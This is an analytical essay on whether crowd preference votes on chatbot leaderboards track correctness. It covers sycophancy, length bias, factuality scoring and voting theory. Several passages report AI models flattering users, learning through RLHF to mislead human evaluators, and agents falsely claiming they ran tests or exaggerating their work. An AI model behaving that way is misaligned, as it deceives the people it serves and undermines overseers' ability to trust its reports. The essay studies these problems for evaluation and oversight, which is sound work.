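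*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study that is closer to an Arena vote, because participants compared systems directly. Five hundred people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

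But stronger flattery does not always win more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Quality ratings were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell once the responses became openly sycophantic. The fall seemed smaller when the subject was a personal relationship. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a baseline chatbot had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41, ahead of two deliberately sycophantic versions. An "objective" version averaged 3.76, and people also trusted it less.

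These results suggest that people dislike both criticism and obvious flattery, and prefer mild validation. The baseline chatbot was probably not neutral, since ordinary models affirm people much more readily than humans do. Mild validation may also be harder for voters to discount, because it doesn't look like flattery. Warning people may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

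None of these experiments used Arena's votes, and they mostly dealt with personal conflicts and opinions. A user who asks for a bug fix gives the model less to agree with. Of the English-language votes from 2025 that Caoui classified, 19% concerned practical guidance and 4% casual conversation. Models' agreement with users may therefore have a modest effect on the overall ranking, although it was a serious enough problem elsewhere that OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

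### When longer answers are better

Not all of this is bias. A longer answer may be more complete, and a table may be the clearest way to compare six phones. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Caoui likewise treats his length estimate as reflecting a preference for both length and completeness.

Voters also seem to adjust their preferences to the task rather than simply reward length. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for factual lookups, where a long answer has less to add. Caoui found that tables helped most with information and practical advice, and did little or lost votes in writing tasks. In 2023 experiments by Hosking and colleagues, ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

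This is a good reason to leave much of the effect of length and layout in the scores if the aim is to rank models by how much people like their answers. Oversight is different, because an answer can have a clear, useful layout and still be false, as with the neat expense table that left out two entries. The longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues may well have been more pleasant to read, but they did not help people identify the wrong answers.

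Judging an answer is also different from relying on it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, argues that length and friendliness can fool a person who is comparing two answers for its own sake, while a person debugging a program soon settles on the model that solves the problem. His evidence is that many people considered Claude Sonnet the best model for most of 2024 while it struggled on the leaderboard. This is anecdotal, but it fits the direction in which style control moved the Claude models.

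### What style control cannot remove

Style control can credit only the features in its formula. Suppose models write longer answers when they check their results, and voters like the checks. The formula has a term for length but none for checking, so length gets the credit, and the adjustment lowers the scores of the models that check most. LMSYS acknowledged this limit in 2024 and hoped to run randomised trials. Such a trial could, for instance, show voters the same model's answer with and without padding. The work on tone in April 2025 was still observational.

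Using a single coefficient is also a problem because it averages over thorough and padded answers, so it penalizes thorough answers too much and padded ones too little. The same correction applies to factual lookups and essays, although length matters much less to voters on lookups.

The version of the formula that Bakshi and colleagues describe covers length and formatting but omits other influences, including hedging, irrelevant citations and agreement with the user. Agreement is especially hard to add because it depends on what the user believes as well as on the answer. The 2025 tone classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it could detect that an answer was cheerful but not that it endorsed a mistake in the question, which a calm, neutral answer can also do.

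Plausibility may be the hardest feature to remove. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) took 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Arena and had language models score the explanations on 12 qualities. They defined plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right "regardless of truth", and scored correctness separately. Plausibility, correctness and completeness were among the best predictors of people's votes. When the researchers scored a sample by hand, plausibility came second and correctness fourth. The hand-scored sample was limited and the language models' scores contain mistakes, so the exact order means little. Correct explanations usually sound right too, so adjusting for plausibility would also remove much of the credit voters give for correctness.

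## Do voters catch errors?

A voter catches an error by noticing a particular fault in an answer and being able to say what it is. A visitor who sees that two expenses are missing from the table has done this, but finding the table vaguely unconvincing is not enough. If both kinds of visitor vote against it, Arena receives the same vote from each, with no information about what the fault is or where it appears.

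A voter may also catch an error and vote for the answer anyway. If one answer has a small mistake and the other is useless, choosing the first is sensible, but the vote then counts in favour of an answer the voter knows is faulty. If both answers make the same mistake, a vote for either doesn't record it. Li and colleagues object to win-or-lose votes for a similar reason. When they had language models score answers to 80 test questions on each quality separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo unexpectedly beat the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic. A single preference score would have hidden this result.

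### The "both are bad" button

The closest voters can come to reporting an error is to reject both answers, using a button the site added five days after its launch. Chen and colleagues model voters as rejecting a pair when they perceive even the better answer as below the lowest quality they will accept. So if one answer is acceptable, the vote doesn't record the other's faults, however serious they are. A rejection also doesn't distinguish a false answer from a refusal, a dull poem or a reply in the wrong language.

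Voters reject both answers somewhat more often when the models are weaker. In the votes from 2023 and 2024, they did so 20.4% of the time for the weakest third of model pairs and 14.5% of the time for the strongest third. People who had already voted at least ten times rejected the same model pairs 2.6 percentage points more often than less experienced voters did in the same month, perhaps because they had learned what to look for. The public log contains no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether the rejected answers had more mistakes.

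In *Human level representation?*, a discussion that the user ehalit opened on the AI platform Hugging Face, a participant suggested counting each vote that rejects both answers as a win for human intelligence against both models. This would at least give the ranking a fixed opponent that a model could lose to. Chen and colleagues propose asking every voter to choose between the answers and to judge separately whether each is acceptable. They also suggest showing voters answers with known flaws, to find out whether harsher voters are reading more closely or just demanding more. Developers would not learn from any of these proposals what was wrong with an answer, but the test with known flaws would measure how often voters notice them.

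### What fact-checkers noticed and voters didn't

In a 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students did not know which model wrote which answer and checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The original voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

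The agreement between voters and students is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the contests, with 76% to 81% of the votes and 82% to 89% of the students' verdicts. If those figures leave out ties, two judges who picked GPT-4-Turbo at these rates without regard to the answers would agree 67% to 75% of the time. Voters and students agreed a few points more often than that on average. Much of their agreement could therefore come from a shared impression that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, without voters detecting any errors.

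In January 2026, Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations and training data to AI developers, reported a far worse result after re-examining 500 votes from the leaderboard. It disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, a visitor preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer placed it correctly.

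Both examples clearly show voters rewarding an error. The 52% disagreement rate is much harder to interpret. Two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, and a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so Surge agreed with the voters about as often as it would have by chance. The voters may have been careless, but the answers may also have been close in quality or the prompts a matter of taste, in which case careful judges would often disagree too. Surge headed the result "52% Wrong", counting every disagreement as the voter's mistake. It gives no sampling method and no measurements to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

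Surge pays people to evaluate models, so it also has a commercial reason to think poorly of volunteers. *Free user votes replace paid raters*, by the investment research firm Sacra, contrasts Arena's unpaid votes with this kind of paid work. The examples show that voters miss errors, including some that are easy to check, but 52% is not a usable estimate of how often they do.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

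Measuring how often people miss errors requires answers already known to be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge such answers from a model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This common method trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A reward model usually supplies the ratings, because training needs far more of them than people could give.

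In the reading task, each evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the answer a model chose, with its argument for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

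Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, after a pilot study found that people check programs with only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
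|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. Readers approved more answers because they accepted more wrong ones. With the first kind of training, readers did worse than if they had guessed.

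The evaluators don't seem to have been lazy. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The faults had become harder to find. After training, the model that answered reading questions backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their tests. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test before training, but some now passed all three to five tests that a student wrote.

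Arena voters have some advantages over these evaluators. They see two answers, so a contradiction can warn them that at least one is wrong, and they often know something about the subject of their own question. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were told to look for errors, had the source text and had money at stake, and they still accepted close to a third of the untrained models' wrong programs and over 40% of their wrong answers about the text.

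### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from serious bugs. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. In most cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good.

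Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes, with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. They think the general danger is real, but that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary training produces it. They are less sure about the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the result.

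Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models to imitate people with no time to check a long text. Many human judges are in that position, but this doesn't explain why the model itself had to answer questions about a story when most of the text was missing from its input.

The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections are mainly about how the model became misleading. People accepted the wrong answers at the rates in the table, whatever produced those answers. The figures from before RLHF matter most here because they don't depend on the disputed training. The increase after RLHF is much weaker evidence about commercial models. The time limit probably explains many of the errors in the pre-RLHF figures. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed,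 so the readers had to judge an argument about a passage they didn't have time to read in full.

### Answers that the voter can try out

The programmers accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers did, possibly because they could run the code. Arena's visitors can often run code too. In Code Arena, its web development section, a visitor asks for a website or game, two anonymous models each build a version, and the visitor can click through both before voting.

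There is some evidence that correctness counts for more in such votes. *Computer Agent Arena*, a study of agents that operate a computer for a user, analysed 2,201 votes on 12 agents and found that overall correctness influenced preference most. Agents that interacted with the user or corrected their own mistakes also won more votes, even when they completed about as much of the task as other agents.

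Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, examined the same question less directly, using AI models as judges instead of voters. Most of them work for Arena, which presented the study in November 2026. For each of 6,858 votes from Code Arena, a model tried to predict which of two websites the voter had preferred. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of an AI agent using the site for up to 30 steps.

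The recording helped the first judge, though less than the screenshot had, which suggests that votes depended on more than how a site looked when it opened. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the screenshot or the recording. The sample favours careful voters, because Chi and colleagues kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. They also removed sites that failed to build, a fault that visitors would almost certainly notice.

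Their second dataset bears more directly on whether people catch errors. It comes from 67 conversations in which users of Arena's Agent Mode developed games over 828 turns. An AI model searched these conversations for complaints, such as the player falling through the platforms, and rewrote each one as a requirement that the game had failed to meet. A human reviewer then checked each requirement against the game. The reviewer found that the games failed 323 requirements, nearly five per conversation, and met 89, mostly because the agent had since fixed the problem.

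These users caught errors in the full sense, noticing specific faults and describing them in enough detail for someone else to confirm. But they gave these descriptions in messages to the agent, and a vote on the finished game would not have recorded them. The dataset cannot show how many faults users missed, because it includes only those that somebody complained about.

Chi and colleagues gave AI judges the list of requirements and asked which ones the games met. GPT 5.6 Sol correctly identified 63.0% of the broken requirements from the code alone and 71.1% when it could also play the game. It correctly identified 91.0% and 92.1% of the working requirements, so playing helped it find faults but barely helped it recognize what worked. Without the list, the judges struggled to discover what was broken, whether or not they could play the game. Arena's voters don't have a list either, although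 they know what they asked for.

Trying an application out also makes a judge harder to mislead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that when a judge only reads the code, models in training learn to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code, and that a judge which operates the web page avoids this problem. A person who never opens the code is presumably not swayed by its length either, but an attractive page with a broken button could still mislead them if they never press it.

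### Expert prompts

Voters who know the subject should miss fewer errors. In November 2025 the site launched Arena Expert, a ranking based on the most expert-level prompts its users send. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published that December, compared 139 models on these prompts and on general ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Claude's expected share of votes against Grok is 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

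LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the ranking selects people by the prompts they write, not their qualifications, and hard prompts could separate two models more clearly no matter who votes. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9, as one would expect if these voters reward accuracy. But Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and only 52 with it. LMArena did not compare the votes with correct answers, so it is unclear whether expert voters notice more errors or have different tastes. Experts can also miss errors, as did the experienced programmers who accepted wrong programs.

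### When an error decides the vote

A vote is most likely to reflect an error when the voter encounters it before voting. If a game character falls through the floor within seconds, anyone can see that something is wrong, and the voter will probably choose the other game if it works. But if a program fails only on very large inputs, the person who asked for it may not find out until weeks after voting.

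Using the answer to a factual question seldom exposes a mistake in it. Someone who is told the wrong scene for a line in *The Wizard of Oz* will catch the error only if they already know the scene or look it up, and Arena gives them no particular reason to look it up. The hundreds of visitors who asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" could count the letters themselves, so they may well have voted against wrong answers. People who ask because they don't know, and who can't quickly check, are much less able to catch errors, and they are the people a wrong answer is most likely to harm.

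An error that a voter notices will decide their vote only if it matters more to them than all the other differences between the two answers, including length and confident tone, which win votes on their own. A wrong date in a well-organised history essay may not matter that much. The other answer also has to be free of the error, or at least less affected by it. As models improve and learn from similar data, two of them may well make the same mistake on the same prompt. A voter who spots it can then only reject both answers or choose between them on other grounds.

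## Does the ranking follow correctness?

A pairwise vote compares an answer only with another answer, not with ground truth. Both may be wrong, so winning the vote does not show that an answer is correct.

A leaderboard that doesn't verify answers could still help an overseer choose among models if those that make fewer mistakes tended to rank higher. But even a perfect ranking of models by accuracy would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. For *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, researchers at Boston University had an AI judge score the accuracy of about 257,000 Arena answers from 0 to 10. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in those scores, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model.

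### Votes lean towards accuracy

The Boston researchers also compared the accuracy scores with people's votes. When two answers had different scores, the higher-scored one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. This rose to 64% when the scores fell into different bands (low, middle or high). Voters therefore favour accuracy, but far from reliably.

Voters punish serious errors more than small ones. With style and model held constant, researchers estimate that a typical voter picks a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, but picks a 7 over a 3 in 73% of cases. They also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight at all. That figure depends on assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. The data are equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring them.

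These figures rely on scores from an AI model, GLM 5.2, which was given only the prompt and the answer, so the scores are estimates and not ground truth. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with most of the high scores but put only 46% of the middle-band answers in the same band. Random scoring mistakes would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, but if confident prose leads both the judge and the voters to favor the same inaccurate answers, voters would look more sensitive than they are.

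Rankings of whole models are also somewhat related to ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a preference leaderboard run by the French government. The leaderboard's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across the 38 models they could match. The correlation was 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and between 0.38 and 0.70 with five other benchmarks, each with only 10 to 17 matching models.

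This is good evidence that votes separate strong models from weak ones. It is weaker evidence about the order at the top of a leaderboard, because the comparison includes small and old models that do badly on almost everything. Adjusting for formatting did not appear to make the ranking follow correctness more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjustment slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, although every change was within the margin of error.

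### Arena's factuality leaderboard

Arena introduced a more direct measure on July 14, 2026. In its announcement, it acknowledged that checking facts by hand is slow and that votes may therefore not reflect them.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. AI search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using claims whose truth it has already established. It then averages the probabilities for each answer and counts the answer with the higher average as the winner on factuality, with a larger gap counting as a stronger win.

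By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles in its text section and 40,000 in its search section. In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. Answers averaged five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If false claims were scattered at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one. The real share should be lower, because false claims probably cluster in the worse answers, but voters must still see them often.

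To combine the two kinds of result, Arena looks for the single set of scores that minimises

0.75 × (misfit to people's votes) + 0.25 × (misfit to the factuality contests)

apart from a small technical correction. Misfit here means how improbable the scores make the results, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation. Arena also scales the factuality results so that they vary as much as the votes do.

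Visitors see this ranking only if they open the leaderboard's filters, choose "Corrections" and then select "Factuality". Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% weight because the checking is "very pedantic" and a model can avoid all false claims by making none. It adds that most people would prefer a full answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high. Neither page explains why the setting is off by default, though it may be for the same reasons. Most visitors presumably leave it off and see a ranking based on preference alone.

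Arena found that as factuality is given more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. The scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. MUFG's *AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's newsletter, lists Muse Spark fifth on Arena on July 23, nine days after the factuality ranking appeared.

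Over time, preference scores have risen for nearly every company, but only OpenAI has steadily improved its factuality as well. The most factual Gemini models were still the 2.5 series, from 2025. Grok 4.1, which had narrowly outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts, was much less factual than the earlier Grok 4.

Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning that one score gives little information about the other. The French correlations were higher, at over 0.7, but the two studies measured different things. A benchmark like GPQA Diamond tests whether a model can answer a fixed set of hard questions, while Arena measured the share of true claims in the model's own answers. A model can do well on the first and poorly on the second if it fills its answers with uncertain details.

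Refusals also weaken the correlation. Arena treats an answer with no checkable claims as perfectly factual. Such an answer ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. A model that refused every request would therefore never lose a factuality contest, but voters would rightly put it last. Some of the disagreement between the two scores comes from cases like this, where voters made no mistake.

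The average counts every claim equally, so nine trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood score about 90%, and a model can raise its average by adding safe, obvious statements. The average also misses errors that cannot be checked against the web. No web page contains the correct total of one visitor's expenses, so the table with two missing entries could go unpenalized.

AI agents do the checking, so this ranking's information about correctness does not come from the voters, which also matters for human oversight. Arena justifies using agents partly by observing that models are becoming better than people at checking facts, which may well be true. But in September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Looking up a claim leaves less room for this bias than choosing the better answer, but does not remove it.

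### Other measures of accuracy

Benchmarks with known answers avoid some of these difficulties, because people establish the correct answers before any model is tested. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google that combines four tests. For the test of models' memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed answers to questions that interest many users. Three people then independently checked each answer on the web and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed it. Questions that failed were corrected or discarded. The final set has 2,104 questions, all of which five strong open-weight models had answered wrongly.

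Gemini 3 Pro came first overall with 68.8%, and Google's previous model came second. Google built the benchmark and used its own models to draft and grade answers, which is a reason for caution. However, the human checks make the reference answers fairly trustworthy.

Even with ground truth, the most accurate model depends on how the benchmark treats questions that a model declines to answer. These are some of the results on the 1,884 questions that allowed web search:

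| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions it answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 87.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 89.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 73.1% | 12.6% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked sixth of 15 models across all questions but was the most accurate on those it answered. Someone who will act on an answer without checking it might reasonably choose Claude, while someone who can check might prefer Gemini 3 Pro. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) accounts for this difference by deducting marks for wrong guesses, so a model scores better by saying it doesn't know than by answering wrongly.

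Cheng and colleagues also provide a partial check on Arena's finding that Gemini became less factual. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the memory test, compared with 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the older model was better at staying within the contents of a document, scoring 74.2% against 69.0%.

BullshitBench ranks the companies very differently. Peter Gostev, who presented it on Arena's site in March 2026, wrote 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense, and tested whether models would say so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 91%, and Arena reports that Claude models took the top 11 places. OpenAI's and Google's best models scored 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three AI judges, but a single biased judge could hardly produce a gap that large. Claude models reject false premises far more often than their rivals, but their standing falls when Arena counts the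 true claims in their answers.

Giskard, a company that evaluates AI models, has also reported a gap between popularity and accuracy. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* describes its tests, in which LMArena's top models were not necessarily the most resistant to making things up. Giskard's later *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found that newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. Correctness involves several abilities, and a preference ranking can follow one, such as knowledge of science, while hardly reflecting another.

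### How the less accurate model can win

A ranking can favour the less accurate model even when voters lean towards correct answers. In an invented example, model A is right on 90% of prompts and model B on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When only one of them is right, voters notice a quarter of the time and vote for the correct answer. In all other cases they choose by style and prefer B 60% of the time. B wins about 58% of the votes.

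| Which answers are right | Share of prompts | B's votes if voters notice a quarter of cases | B's votes if voters notice every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| Only A's | 18% | 45% | 0% |
| Only B's | 8% | 70% | 100% |
| Neither | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| All prompts | 100% | 58% | 52% |

B makes twice as many mistakes as A but still wins 58% of the votes, a lead of about 57 points on Arena's scale. Even if voters noticed whenever only one answer was right, B would win about 52%, a lead of about 17 points. The models are both right or both wrong on 74% of prompts, and style decides the votes on those prompts.

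Voters in this example are about as sensitive to accuracy as real ones seem to be. When exactly one answer is right, it gets about 60% of the votes, close to the 58% and 64% that the Boston researchers measured. B wins if these voters prefer its style more than about 51% of the time. If they noticed every error, the threshold would be about 57%.

Assuming that mistakes are independent probably overstates how closely votes follow correctness. Real models often fail on the same prompts, which leaves fewer cases where correctness can decide the vote. If B failed on twice as many prompts as A, including every prompt that A failed on, B would still win 54% of the time even if voters noticed every mistake.

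Harder prompts would help only if voters can spot the errors. If A is right on 60% of them and B on 40%, voters who notice every error give A 55% of the votes, but voters who notice only a quarter of the errors still give B 56%.

Arena's factuality weight would also help A. If every answer makes one claim, a 25% weight cuts B's lead from 57 points to about 34, and A would lead only if the weight exceeded 60%. Real answers make several claims and rarely tie exactly, so the effect on Arena may be larger. But the example casts some doubt on Arena's statement that, at 25%, models that aren't factual "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard."

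### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a crowd comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. An odd number of people, n, vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is above one half, and the voters' chances of being right are independent. Condorcet's theorem states that the probability of a correct majority then increases with n and approaches certainty. That probability is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

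C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k voters who are right.

With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

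Votes can fail to be independent even when people vote in secret and never meet, because voters who saw the same misleading evidence can make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make voters' errors correlated. It argues that Condorcet's two conditions can almost never be justified together. Votes are plausibly independent only if one considers a single problem with all its evidence fixed, but on some problems the evidence misleads nearly everyone, so voters are more often wrong than right.

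Suppose voters have a 60% chance of being right on four fifths of questions and a 40% chance on the rest, where the false answer sounds better. A single voter is right 56% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding voters cannot improve on that. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the majority of an infinitely large crowd errs exactly as often as circumstances push voters' chance of being right below one half. It also calculates how much shared influences reduce a crowd's effective size. If the correlation between votes is 0.05, even a million voters give a result no steadier than 20 independent ones would.

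Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace Condorcet's second condition with a weaker one: problems on which voters are likely to be right must be more common than problems on which they are, to the same degree, likely to be wrong. Under this condition, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but not infallible. This is a sensible defence of crowds in general, and it would support using many voters to check a single answer.

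According to the Boston researchers, every prompt in Arena's public data gets one vote, so no majority ever forms about a particular answer. The theorem can apply only to the question of which of two models is more accurate, with each vote on a different prompt serving as a piece of evidence. In the example of models A and B, A is more accurate but gets only 42% of the votes. A would win a majority of 101 such votes about 5% of the time, and a majority of several thousand almost never. This would happen even if the votes were independent, because a taste that most voters share has pushed the chance of a correct vote below one half.

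Dietrich and Spiekermann give one reason to think such incompetence shouldn't last. A voter who learned that they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements. But Arena voters have little chance to learn this, because the site never tells them which answer was correct.

### Where no answer is correct

All of this assumes that one of the two answers is right, but many requests have no right answer. A person who asks for a birthday poem or a gentler way to word an email is the best authority on which version they like. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking voters what they "prefer" invites them to report a preference, while asking which option is "better" can invite a judgement that may be mistaken. Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer, so it would be unfair to fault the votes for recording preferences.

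Large crowds are well suited to measuring what most visitors like, because votes are direct evidence of it and more votes give a better estimate. Researchers who work with the votes often treat them as a measure of preference. Miroyan and colleagues wrote that they do not regard the preferred answer as the objectively correct one. In their check of 100 votes on search models, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, which is respectable for a matter of taste.

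Preferences also contain information that accuracy benchmarks don't measure. The Boston researchers simulated a service that knows each user's tastes and picks the most suitable of ten models' answers. They predict that users would prefer the service's pick to the most popular model's answer 65% of the time, even though the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for the most popular model.

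This defence covers much of what people use chatbots for. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found that most concerned recommendations, feelings or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error. Two of the errors concerned health, including an underestimate of how often pregnancy is fatal in the United States. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. Arena found checkable claims in a much larger share of its own battles, so many votes that express a legitimate preference also reward or penalise answers containing claims the voter never checked.

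## Can votes detect deception?

False claims about a model's own work are harder to check than false claims about the world, which a fact-checker can find without knowing anything about the model. If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) reports that it tested a program, no web page can confirm or refute this. The evidence is in the record of what the agent did, which Arena's voters don't consult and may not have.

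### Deception and honest error

For the purposes of oversight, a model deceives a user when it gives them a false picture of what it knows or did, despite having an accurate one. An honest error is a false statement that the model had some reason to believe. An agent that misreads test output and reports that every test passed has made an honest error. It deceives the user if it reports this when the output plainly lists three failures, or when it hasn't run any tests.

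This definition leaves out intent, which is hard to establish for a model. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows what a definition that required intent would exclude. Its author had not seen models, or at least Anthropic's, lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but had found their output on very hard tasks to be quite often extremely misleading. Someone who releases untested code because of a misleading report is no better off if the model didn't mean to mislead.

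The remedy still depends on whether a false report comes from deception or error. A more capable model should misread fewer test results, but its false reports could also be more convincing.

### Two identical reports

Suppose a programmer gives two agents the same bug to fix. Both make the same correct change to the code and finish with the message "All tests passed." Agent A ran the tests and agent B did not. The programmer reads both answers and votes.

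The programmer sees the same thing on the screen from both agents, so the vote cannot depend on which agent told the truth. Each agent would win about half of many such votes, and collecting more would not help. Running the tests would not expose B either, because B's change happens to be correct. The tests would pass, and the programmer would conclude that both reports were true. Catching B requires only a quick look at the list of commands each agent ran.

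B's false report did no harm this time, and a ranking of code could reasonably treat the two answers as equal. But the programmer now has a little more reason to trust B's reports, even though they have no basis, and B may make the same report when its next untested change is wrong.

Agents that run tests probably find more of their own mistakes, so their code should be better on average and might win more votes. But overstated reports can also win votes for worse work. Redwood Research found that runs in which an agent cheats and exaggerates "accomplish less but look better", which partly explains why AI reviewers' ratings were a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. The reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and described what kind. People may be less gullible than these AI reviewers, but Arena's voters get no such instructions.

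### When two answers conflict

Comparing two models' answers can expose a false claim that a user might miss when talking to only one. Suppose a programmer asks two agents to run the existing tests on the same unchanged code. One reports that all 212 passed, and the other reports that three failed and names them. Unless the tests give different results from one run to the next, at least one report is false. The disagreement gives the programmer a reason to be suspicious, and they can run the three named tests to check.

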